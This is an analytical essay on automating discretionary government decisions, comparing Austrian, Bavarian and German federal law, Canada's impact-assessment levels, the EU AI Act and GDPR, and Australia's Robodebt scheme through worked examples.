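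Suppose the market town were in Austria and allocated pitches by formal decision. Its council could designate the allocation for automation, and its points scheme would fix the exercise of discretion in advance. If the honey seller received an automated refusal, she could send a one-sentence reply and have an official decide her application afresh. By then the forty pitches may be gone, and reopening another trader's admission would conflict with the duty to spare acquired rights. If the law treats the applicants as parties to one another's decisions, any of the twenty-five unsuccessful applicants could also cancel a winner's pitch with an equally short letter. A right to a fresh decision therefore works better for a parking permit than for a competition, unless the town holds back a few pitches until the two weeks have passed.

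### Bavaria's act of December 2026

Bavaria went further. Florian Herrmann, the head of the state chancellery, announced after a cabinet meeting that AI would be able to make discretionary decisions, as Deutschlandfunk's *Bayern* (2026) reported on 19 May. The state parliament passed the Fifth Modernisation Act on 2 December with the votes of the two governing parties, the CSU and the Free Voters.

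The Bayerischer Landtag's July bill, the *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), added two sentences to Bavaria's procedure act. The sentence in Article 10 permits fully automatic procedures and the use of AI, "subject to other requirements". The sentence in Article 35 reads, in translation: "An administrative act can be issued entirely by automatic means." Neither mentions discretion. Section 35a contains almost the same sentence as Article 35 but adds two conditions. By omitting them, the Bavarian wording opens discretionary decisions to software.

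The government's official reasons present both sentences as clarifications of a law that was already open to new technology. *Was darf KI?*, a report by the news agency dpa carried by Antenne Bayern, describes a larger change, stating that until now an official has always had to make discretionary decisions. The Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD) had proposed amendments that would have kept this requirement. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, Johannes Becher, deputy leader of the Greens in the parliament, complained that the act contained neither restrictions nor the transparency that citizens need. His complaint suggests that the act kept the breadth of the July wording.

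The July bill refers to Bavaria's existing Digital Act for safeguards. Authorities must regularly check automatic systems for suitability, objectivity and economy, and must secure the use of AI with suitable controls and legal protection. An authority may enforce a fully automated decision immediately only if a statute authorises it. None of these safeguards corresponds to Austria's test phase or its right to a new decision by a person.

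The government argued that AI would make some decisions more efficient, faster and more consistent. Herrmann added that it would base decisions on broader knowledge, and that courts also overturn decisions made by officials. He named grants, public procurement, the approval of markets and simple building permits as sensible first uses. The act does not settle where authorities will use AI. Markus Saller of the Free Voters warned against defining and regulating the subject too much.

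Becher called the act a "blank cheque for AI". He accepted automation in standard procedures but wanted people to decide cases that call for experience and tact. Horst Arnold of the SPD said that citizens need decisions made with understanding, not the results of a calculation. He predicted a flood of lawsuits that would just move the bureaucracy into the courts. Stefan Löw of the AfD said that only people can do the weighing that discretion requires. Herrmann accused the opposition of spreading conspiracy theories and likened its doubts to opposing email in government thirty years ago. The comparison is weak, because email only delivered decisions that officials had made.

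Herrmann had made a better argument when he presented the bill, as Christoph Dicke of the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported in an article that БНТ ran in Bulgarian as *Алгоритми вместо социални работници*. Herrmann said that people's discretionary decisions are often estimates of how likely it is that an offender will relapse, a child is in danger or a situation threatens public order. Mario Martini, a law professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, replied that the law requires much more than calculating probabilities. He said officials also have to make value judgements and balance conflicting interests, which he thought AI could not yet do.

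Martini is right about what discretion is. In German law, the existence of a danger is usually one of the conditions for acting, and discretion is the authority's choice of what to do once those conditions are met. Even a perfect forecast of danger would leave that choice open, as in the parole case. His claim about AI's abilities covers only what it cannot do yet.

Detlef Rüsch, a social worker at the youth office in Freising, described one of his own cases to Dicke. He thought a child should leave its family. The colleague who had visited with him disagreed because she gave more weight to the bond between child and parents, and their superior sided with her. Rüsch now believes she was right. They disagreed about how much the bond should count, which supports Martini's view. But Rüsch would have got the case wrong on his own, so it is as much an argument for a second opinion as for human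 judgement. Youth welfare also falls under the federal Social Code, which has its own procedural rules, so the Bavarian act may not apply to such cases.

The opposition had the stronger case on legal protection. The government stressed that anyone can challenge an AI's decision in court, but German administrative courts check only whether an authority stayed within the limits of its discretion and used it for its proper purpose. They do not choose among lawful outcomes. Bavaria also abolished internal objections for most kinds of decision in 2007, so a refused applicant usually has to sue before anybody reconsiders the case. If the town's software refuses the honey seller, a judge may find that ignoring the fire was a legal error and would then normally send the case back to the town. The July wording would allow the town to run the case through the software again. If the judge finds no error,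 the refusal stands without anyone who had the power to choose having considered her case.

### The federal draft

The federal interior ministry has drafted a similar reform of the federal procedure act. Presse Augsburg, citing Politico, quotes a sentence that matches the one in Bavaria's bill and allows authorities to issue administrative acts entirely by automatic means. Each authority would decide whether to use this power and would no longer need a specific law for each use. Permit applications would also be approved automatically after three months. The ministry expects all these changes to save the administration €226 million a year at first and up to €460 million in the long term.

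Unlike the Bavarian bill, the draft limits full automation. Authorities could fully automate a procedure only where there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually, the test that tax offices have used since 2017. The draft gives examples of such a reason: a comprehensible and reasoned request by the applicant for closer examination, a case that strongly affects fundamental rights, and a complex balancing decision. Authorities would have to apply appropriate controls to automated decisions, such as risk-management systems, but the draft does not specify how to design them.

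The ministry had planned for the cabinet to adopt the draft on 2 December. The cabinet approved a package to reduce bureaucracy that day, but *ROUNDUP/Behördenwirrwarr und Berichte*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, does not list the procedure act as part of it. *Bürokratieabbau*, an article on the investor site AktienCheck that cites Reuters, puts the cabinet's decision on the draft in the following week. On 5 December the text was therefore still a ministry draft, and section 35a remained the federal rule.

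By contrast, another 2026 government bill, printed by the Bundestag, would allow authorities to check applicants' statements automatically against public information on the internet, but staff alone would examine and decide each case.

The draft's exceptions would divide the Christmas market applications roughly as the tax test does. Adding up points is not a complex balancing decision. A refusal does restrict a trader's freedom of occupation, a fundamental right, but so do a great many official decisions, and if every such restriction counted as intensive, the exception would apply so often that the rule would mean little. The remaining exception depends on the applicant's own request, so if the honey seller explains the fire in her application and asks somebody to look at it, a person should decide.

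But she has to know that she needs to ask. A trader with nine good years behind her may not suspect that one absence cancels them, and she learns this only from the refusal, after the automatic decision has been made. Austria's objection suits her better because she can make it after seeing the result and without giving reasons. Under the draft's exception, somebody must also decide whether a request is "comprehensible and reasoned", and if software decides, it controls access to the person who is supposed to correct it.

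### Has anyone judged the honey seller's case?

Supporters of fixing discretion in advance can argue that nothing is lost. The council decided in public how to weigh loyal traders against newcomers and local producers against outsiders, and voters can remove its members. The software then only does the addition. On this view, people exercised the judgement earlier and more openly than a clerk working through sixty-five forms, and they automated only capability.

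That is a fair description of most of the applications. Whether it fits the honey seller's depends on what the council considered. If its members discussed traders who miss a year through no fault of their own, and decided to make no exception because excuses are hard to check, then they did judge cases like hers and decided against them. If nobody thought of such cases, the refusal follows from the wording of the scheme, and no one has judged whether a trader should lose nine years' standing because of a fire. Engin and colleagues made the same objection to the idea that people who write rules also make every later decision under them.

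Officials have always worked under internal decrees, and a clerk who only adds up points exercises no more judgement than a program that does the same. German law treats this as a mistake. An authority may follow general guidelines in using its discretion, but it must remain open to unusual cases, and an official who never asks whether a case is unusual has failed to exercise discretion properly. A program that only adds up points makes this error in every unusual case. Automating discretion that a points scheme has fixed in advance is therefore defensible only if something outside the scheme picks out the cases it does not fit.

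Austria relies on the applicant to do this, which works only if the official who takes over has more discretion than the software had. An internal decree guides officials without binding the courts, so it leaves at least some room to argue for an exception. If the council has put its points into a regulation with the force of law, the official must apply the same points and will send the honey seller the same refusal. The right to a new decision by a person would then achieve very little, unless the council writes into the scheme that officials may depart from the points for good reason.

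It could instead write better rules. An amendment might say that illness or fire does not break a trader's attendance, and the program would apply it without error. But the next unusual applicant may have stayed away because the town closed her street for building work, or because she was caring for her father. Each amendment covers only the cases someone has already thought of. This is often good enough, and it is fairer than leaving exceptions to whichever official opens the file. Anyone arguing for individual judgement also has to consider that admitting the honey seller means turning away the trader with nine points, who relied on the published scheme.

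A language model instructed to allocate pitches fairly might take account of the fire described in her letter and restore her nine points, dealing with the unusual case that the points program missed. But the council would not have fixed the discretion in advance, because nobody in authority would have decided how much a fire should count, or whether a trader who writes a moving letter should do better than one who writes a clumsy one. The same holds for a system that learns from ten years of past admissions, because the earlier officials were judging the applicants in front of them, who did not include her.

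The defence based on fixing discretion in advance is therefore strongest for simple rule-based programs, which are also the most likely to overlook an unusual case. A town can reduce this problem by combining the two kinds of software. The points program handles the ordinary applications, and a language model reads all sixty-five for anything the points do not capture. The model can pass a file to an official who may depart from the scheme, but it cannot admit or refuse anyone. To measure how well this works, the town can have officials read a random sample of the refusals that the model did not pass on and count how many they would have decided differently. Austria requires these spot checks anyway.

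## Canada's impact levels and the EU AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks

The German test depends on whether the law leaves an official a choice. Canada's federal government instead scores each system on a questionnaire and requires a person to make the final decision only if the score is high enough. The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI and then exempts systems that play a minor part in the decision.

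Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to summarize applications for a disability pension. A former bus driver sends in sixty pages. Her doctor writes that she could do office work, but her last employer writes that her medication made her fall asleep at her desk most afternoons. The one-page summary includes the doctor's opinion but omits the employer's letter. An officer reads the summary, finds no reason to doubt it, and rejects her application.

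### Which systems Canada's directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets binding rules for about 97 federal institutions, but it doesn't cover some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, launched the directive in March 2019 and amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

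Under the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system if it assists or replaces human judgement, discretion or critical thought in a decision that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, whether or not the software counts as AI. A program that calculates a cost from published prices is outside the directive, as is one that applies a minimum age of eighteen set by regulation. A program that scores applicants or recommends an outcome is covered, even if an officer makes the final decision.

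The guide also lists summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility, so the bus driver's summary is covered. In Germany, section 35a would not have applied to it, because an officer signed the refusal.

In Canada, a department using AI for a decision that involves judgement must fill in a questionnaire, and the answers determine how much a person has to do. The decision is not reserved for an official just because it involves judgement.

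### From sixty-five questions to four levels

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments complete it when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use, and they publish the final result. In the May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

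The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned. The table shows the percentage range for each level alongside the main requirements in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments.

| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | Final decision | Outside review | Approval |
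|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | System may decide | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | System may decide | One expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, possibly ongoing, difficult to reverse | A person | One expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, perpetual, irreversible | A person | Two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

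The line between Levels II and III matters most here. The 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision from Level III upwards. The draft added that people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. Below Level III, people would check the system's quality and override its decisions where necessary, but nobody would have to look at each case. From Level II upwards, the department must tell any client it refuses what the main factors were and how officers used the system's output.

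No impact level prohibits the use of a system. A department can use even a system with irreversible effects if the Treasury Board approves it and a person makes the final decision. In slides on the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime.

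Two scoring rules can keep a system below Level III. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points, which lowers its score. The tool also contains 41 questions about precautions such as audit trails and consultations, worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of these may deduct 15% from its risk score. If a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, the deduction leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves it from Level III to Level II. The department then no longer has to have a person decide the case. That duty is a different kind of protection from an audit trail, which makes errors easier to find afterwards.

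### An insurance model and a work-permit tool

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the answers about one system led to its impact level. The department pays employment insurance and has to recalculate a benefit when it receives new information about the claim. It has about 300,000 of these recalculations each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the "no change" claims so that officers can concentrate on the others.

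The department answered an earlier version of the questionnaire, and its points add up as follows:

- It gets 2 points because without the system it could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient way, and 1 because the decision concerns social assistance.
- The impact questions add 9 points: 2 for partial automation, 1 for effects that are reversible, 1 for effects that are brief, and 1 for each of five areas, such as health and economic interests, in which the department expects little or no impact.
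- The data questions add 18: 4 for using personal information, 2 because that information affects the people it describes, 4 for combining several sources, 4 for connecting to other computer systems, and 4 single points for the data's security class, who controls it and who collected it.

The system's score is therefore 30 points. The maximum in the earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* was 126, so the system scores 23.8%, which puts it at Level I. The department's precautions earned 29 of 46 points, too few for the deduction.

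The question most relevant to the proposal under test is whether the system will make "decisions or assessments that require judgement or discretion". The department answered "No" and got no points. A "Yes" is worth 4, as the immigration department's assessment of another system shows. Those 4 points would have raised the insurance model's score to 34, or 27%, and put it on Level II. The department would then have needed an outside review, a public notice about the system and individual explanations for people it refused, but it would not have needed a person to make the decision.

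The answer "No" is defensible. The law determines the result of each recalculation and the model only predicts that result, so the task needs capability in the sense used here. Somebody exercised judgement earlier, when deciding how many wrongly closed claims to accept in exchange for a smaller backlog. The department puts the model's accuracy at identifying "no change" claims at 90%. If this means that one in ten claims closed as "no change" should have changed, some of those people are missing money. The department says the worst case is closing the claim of someone who was due a higher benefit, yet it rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none.

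Officers check a random sample of the closed claims and recalculate any claim if the claimant enquires. But the Level I rules at the time did not require notice about the system, so claimants might not have known they had a reason to enquire. The 2024 draft would extend the notice requirement to Level I.

The second system belongs to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes software that sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada. The software can find an applicant eligible if the application is routine, but it cannot find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The software follows rules written by staff and uses no machine learning, but IRCC still answered "Yes" to the assessment's question about judgement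 or discretion.

| Area | Maximum (earlier version) | Insurance model | Work-permit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 2 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Type of decision | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 42 | 9 | 20 |
| Data | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 126 | 30 (23.8%) | 52 (41.3%) |
| Level | | I | II |

Without the 4 points for judgement, the work-permit tool would score 48, or 38%, and would stay at Level II. The judgement question can trigger a compulsory human decision only for a system that is otherwise just short of Level III. It carries as many points as connecting to other computer systems, combining several data sources, or having one part of an organisation build the system and another use it. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) keeps the question almost word for word. If it still carries 4 points, its weight has fallen from 3.2% to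 2.4% of the maximum score, because the maximum has grown.

### How far the score reflects what is at stake

The levels are meant to reflect how serious a decision's effects are and whether anyone can undo them, but the points that determine the level measure this only partly. In the current version, a system that got every available point for impact and none elsewhere would score 52 of 169, or 31%. That would put it at Level II, where a person does not have to make the decision. To reach Level III, it would need roughly another 34 points from the other areas.

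In practice, a system with very serious effects would get some of these, since it would probably use personal data and attract public scrutiny. But a system can also score higher because its data are confidential or come from several places. Those are good reasons to handle the data carefully, but they have little to do with whether a person should consider the individual case.

The score also reflects the system's contribution more than the decision as a whole. IRCC stated that the stakes of work-permit decisions were very high, which added 4 points to the score. It then rated the tool's impact in all five areas as little or none, since the tool could only approve. According to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, IRCC also gave Level II to a tool for applications from spouses and partners living in Canada, although few official decisions matter more to a couple. IRCC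 chose to have officers decide these work-permit applications, which Level II did not require.

As a safeguard, IRCC lets software make favourable decisions but leaves every refusal to a person. Whether a decision favours the applicant is thus a third criterion, besides the stakes and the need for judgement, and it has the advantage that a mistaken approval does not hurt the applicant. The department has since automated every step of an approval for some kinds of application, including the final decision, as IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, repeats that its tools do not issue refusals and that officers can concentrate on cases requiring greater judgement.

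This works when approving one person takes nothing away from anyone else. The Christmas market has forty pitches for sixty-five traders, so every automated approval would contribute to another trader's refusal. In *Drawing the Line*, the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) also objects that IRCC's description of its systems as mere operational support for officers no longer captures the full reality. His objection has some force even for a tool that never refuses anyone, because an applicant whom the software does not classify as routine gets a full examination, while a similar applicant whom it does classify as routine has already passed half of it.

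### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few practices outright, including predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Below the bans come "high-risk" systems, and most of these are in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring
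- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and test its accuracy. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. This is weaker than Canada's rule for Levels III and IV, because the Act generally requires that a person can step in without requiring a person to make each decision.

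The courts are the exception, at least in the Act's stated aims. Systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, are high-risk, but software that only removes names from judgments before publication is not. Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them, since "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This is a "never" in the sense used earlier, although a recital guides the interpretation of a law and creates no separate duty.

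These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Four ways out of the high-risk category

Not every program used in a sensitive area has much influence on people. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It names four conditions, any one of which is enough:

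- **A narrow procedural task.** The recitals give the examples of sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications.
- **Improving finished human work**, for instance by polishing the language of a letter that an official has already drafted.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A school might check whether a teacher's grades deviate from that teacher's usual pattern. The system must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
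- **Preparing an assessment**, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation. The parole program with its 18% forecast would therefore be high-risk even if the board described its task as preparatory.

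The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can challenge the classification. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have removed the registration requirement, making wrong classifications harder for outsiders to find.

Whether the model that summarised the bus driver's file is exempt depends largely on the meaning of "preparing". Its provider could argue that the model only condenses a file before an officer assesses it. On a literal reading that satisfies the fourth condition, and one condition is enough. A lawyer for the bus driver would answer that the conditions are only examples of systems with no material influence on a decision. The recitals support the lawyer's reading. They describe exempt systems as having no impact on the substance of a decision, and leaving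 out the employer's letter changed that substance. They also justify the fourth condition by the very low risk that such systems pose to the later assessment.

Her reading is better, because otherwise the exemption would cover software that decides cases in practice. But the provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market, when nobody has seen how officers will use it. An index leaves the officer to read all sixty pages, whereas a summary selects what the officer reads, and selecting the facts that matter in a case is part of judging it. If the model also rated the driver's capacity for work as "moderate", it would be evaluating her health, and the rule on profiling would make the system high-risk.

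Canada avoids this difficulty by counting summaries for officers as covered from the start. The drawback is that a department has to complete the questionnaire even for a summary that nobody relies on much.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's GDPR protects people in the bus driver's position differently. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

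On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU limited how far organisations could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign at the end. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave her the figure and an outline of its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

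The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The customer could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA, which did know, would not have made a decision.

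Under the ruling, the answer depends on what people do with a score. Suppose two banks buy the same scores, and one refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain figure. The other asks all such applicants for payslips and lends to 40 of every 100. The first bank draws strongly on the score and the second probably does not, although their software and formal procedure could be identical. The Court set no percentage, so national courts have to decide how much reliance is enough. A high rate of agreement with the score does not settle the question, because a careful reviewer would often agree with an accurate score.

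SCHUFA's product was a probability, so the Court did not have to consider summaries. But its reasoning could extend to the bus driver's case if officers nearly always decide as the summary suggests. The benefits office could test the summaries' influence by giving a sample of complete files to officers who have not seen the summaries and comparing their decisions with the original ones. If the decisions often differ, the summaries are influencing outcomes, whatever the provider intended.

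In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal is in a separate part of the omnibus package, on data law. It would make such decisions easier for private businesses to justify, but Article 22 would still cover scores like SCHUFA's.

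### Decisions the criteria misplace

Awarding the grants office's last grant of the year has low stakes but takes a lot of judgement. If a Canadian federal department ran the scheme, choosing between the children's swimming lessons and the pensioners' club would score 4 points for judgement. But the software would need little personal data, the sum is small, and the loser can apply again next year. The software would probably be rated Level I or II, so it could make the choice alone. In the EU, Annex III doesn't list small grants to clubs, and Article 22 protects only individuals. Of the tests considered so far, only section 35a would clearly require an official to choose.

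Someone who cares mainly about harm will find that acceptable, since a bad choice costs a club a few hundred euros, but it is less acceptable to someone who thinks residents are entitled to have accountable people set the town's priorities. A thousand small grants also add up to a policy on which kinds of club survive, and assessing each grant on its own misses that effect.

Annex III can miss serious decisions because it covers only eight areas. Trade licensing is not among them, so a system that recommended which "unreliable" German traders to close down would not be high-risk on that ground, although a closure can end a livelihood. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict the system if officials simply adopted its recommendations. Canada's questionnaire applies to any administrative decision by an institution it covers, whatever the area, and its categories include licences.

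The EU AI Act would probably rank the two Canadian systems in nearly the opposite order. Annex III covers migration, but the Act does not normally cover software that only follows rules written by people, so the work-permit tool would probably be outside it. The insurance model learns from data, helps determine what public benefit a person receives and makes a prediction about that person's claim. It would probably count as high-risk, although it reached only the lowest level in Canada. The Canadian level depends on what could go wrong in the decision, while classification under the AI Act depends first on whether the software is AI and where it is used.

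Both systems make allowance for tasks that really are routine. Canada's directive does not cover calculations or the application of clear statutory criteria, however much money is involved. That is sensible for a criterion such as an age limit. But the department decides for itself whether a program only calculates. If it wrongly decides that the program does, it never fills in the questionnaire, so the later questions about judgement, stakes and reversibility cannot correct the mistake.

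## Robodebt: a decision wrongly treated as a calculation

From July 2015 to November 2019, under a scheme Australians called Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services wrongly treated the question of whether someone had been overpaid benefits as arithmetic, and used software to answer it for hundreds of thousands of people. The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records.

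Robodebt's software followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, as describing "a system of business rules" that was extremely rigid. Robodebt is still relevant to AI because officials misjudged what kind of task they had before they chose any software. An agency could misjudge a task in the same way and give it to a language model.

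### How averaging produced a debt

Under Australian law, the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total from each employer, covering the year or the part of it the employer had stated. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department compared this total with the income the person had reported and asked them to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period. It recorded an overpayment, which the department treated as a debt, whenever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

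This example uses invented figures in Australian dollars. A kitchen hand earns $2,000 a fortnight from July, when the tax year starts, until the end of December. She then has no work for the thirteen fortnights to the end of June, so she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 in a fortnight.

She earned $26,000 in the year, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. An income of $1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of $800, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $400 each fortnight. Over thirteen fortnights this comes to $5,200, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to $5,720, although she actually owes nothing.

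The software's arithmetic was correct, but the $26,000 total alone could not distinguish the kitchen hand from somebody who earned $1,000 every fortnight. If that person had claimed benefit for thirteen fortnights without reporting any income, the $5,200 debt would be real. If the kitchen hand's employer had stated that she worked from July to December, the software would have put $2,000 in each of those fortnights and found no debt. Her debt therefore depended on how precisely a former employer had filled in a form, and employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

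Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years do not coincide. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission made this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation.

Once an official knows what a person earned each fortnight, calculating the debt needs only capability. Deciding whether a yearly total is good enough evidence of those earnings takes some judgement, because the official has to weigh it against what the person reported at the time. The law gave officials no discretion over the amount, so Germany's discretion test would not have reserved these decisions for a human.

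### The work that disappeared

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with tax data and treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

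| Task | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officers took about 20,000 files a year | The department planned 866,857 reviews for three past tax years |
| Getting pay records | Officers could require them from employers | The recipient had to find them |
| Noticing an implausible result | An officer had the file open | In most cases, nobody was supposed to look |
| Deciding when the evidence was enough | An officer decided | The software averaged the total if it had no accepted explanation |
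| Calculating the debt | An officer, from the records | The software, often from the average |

An officer who phoned the restaurant would have learned that the kitchen hand left in December. The software took over the calculation, but it could not phone the restaurant or detect that its result might be wrong. The department left recipients to find the evidence and applied a default instead of deciding whether the evidence was enough.

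### How recipients came to carry the burden of proof

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this by treating a recipient's failure to disprove the debt as proof of it. People had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would respond online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years before.

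In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The Commission thought the department should have realised from this that most debts would be based on averaging once the system was automated. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

Answering the letter could produce the same result. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the total, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. If the kitchen hand had confirmed her $26,000, she would have received the same bill as if she had never opened the letter.

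### Legal warnings and court rulings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month said no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging.

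From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. People with plainly wrong debts soon appeared in the news, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. By the end of May 2017, tribunal members had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The department corrected individual debts but did not appeal, so no court ruled on the method. In August 2018, a law firm also wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the policy department never had the advice finalised.

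The government stopped raising debts solely on this basis in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised against the method and a recipient took a test case to court. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

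In 2021 the court declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that a person earned more than they reported, with no evidence that they probably earned a constant amount and nothing else to support the assumption. This leaves room for averaging when somebody has checked that a person's pay was steady. Robodebt omitted that check, which officers had often made before 2015.

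In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe something, and nobody knows how much of the money the government could have claimed lawfully.

The government promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, which gave the victims grounds to claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The two sides signed a new settlement in September 2025, and Justice Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million for compensation, and about 125,000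 people will share in the settlement, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the cancelled debts, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to demand.

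### Was automation at fault, or the method?

The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, disagreed that the machine had failed and blamed people's poor judgement about what a machine could do.

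The scheme's first year supports her argument. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, which the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists as part of Robodebt. Staff handled these cases, but they too used the tax figure to raise a debt if a recipient did not respond. Later, when the online system proved hard to use, the department hired many temporary workers to handle enquiries, and averaging continued. A law requiring an officer to sign every debt would have changed little if officers were instructed to accept the average.

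At the old pace, officers would have needed more than forty years to complete the 866,857 planned reviews. The forecast savings also depended on keeping staff out of most cases. Without staff to ask employers for records, the department used income averaging in place of the missing evidence. The unlawful method and the automation were therefore linked, because averaging let the department automate the decision with the data it had. The Commission did not condemn automation in general. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes its view that automation done well can make services faster and more accessible.

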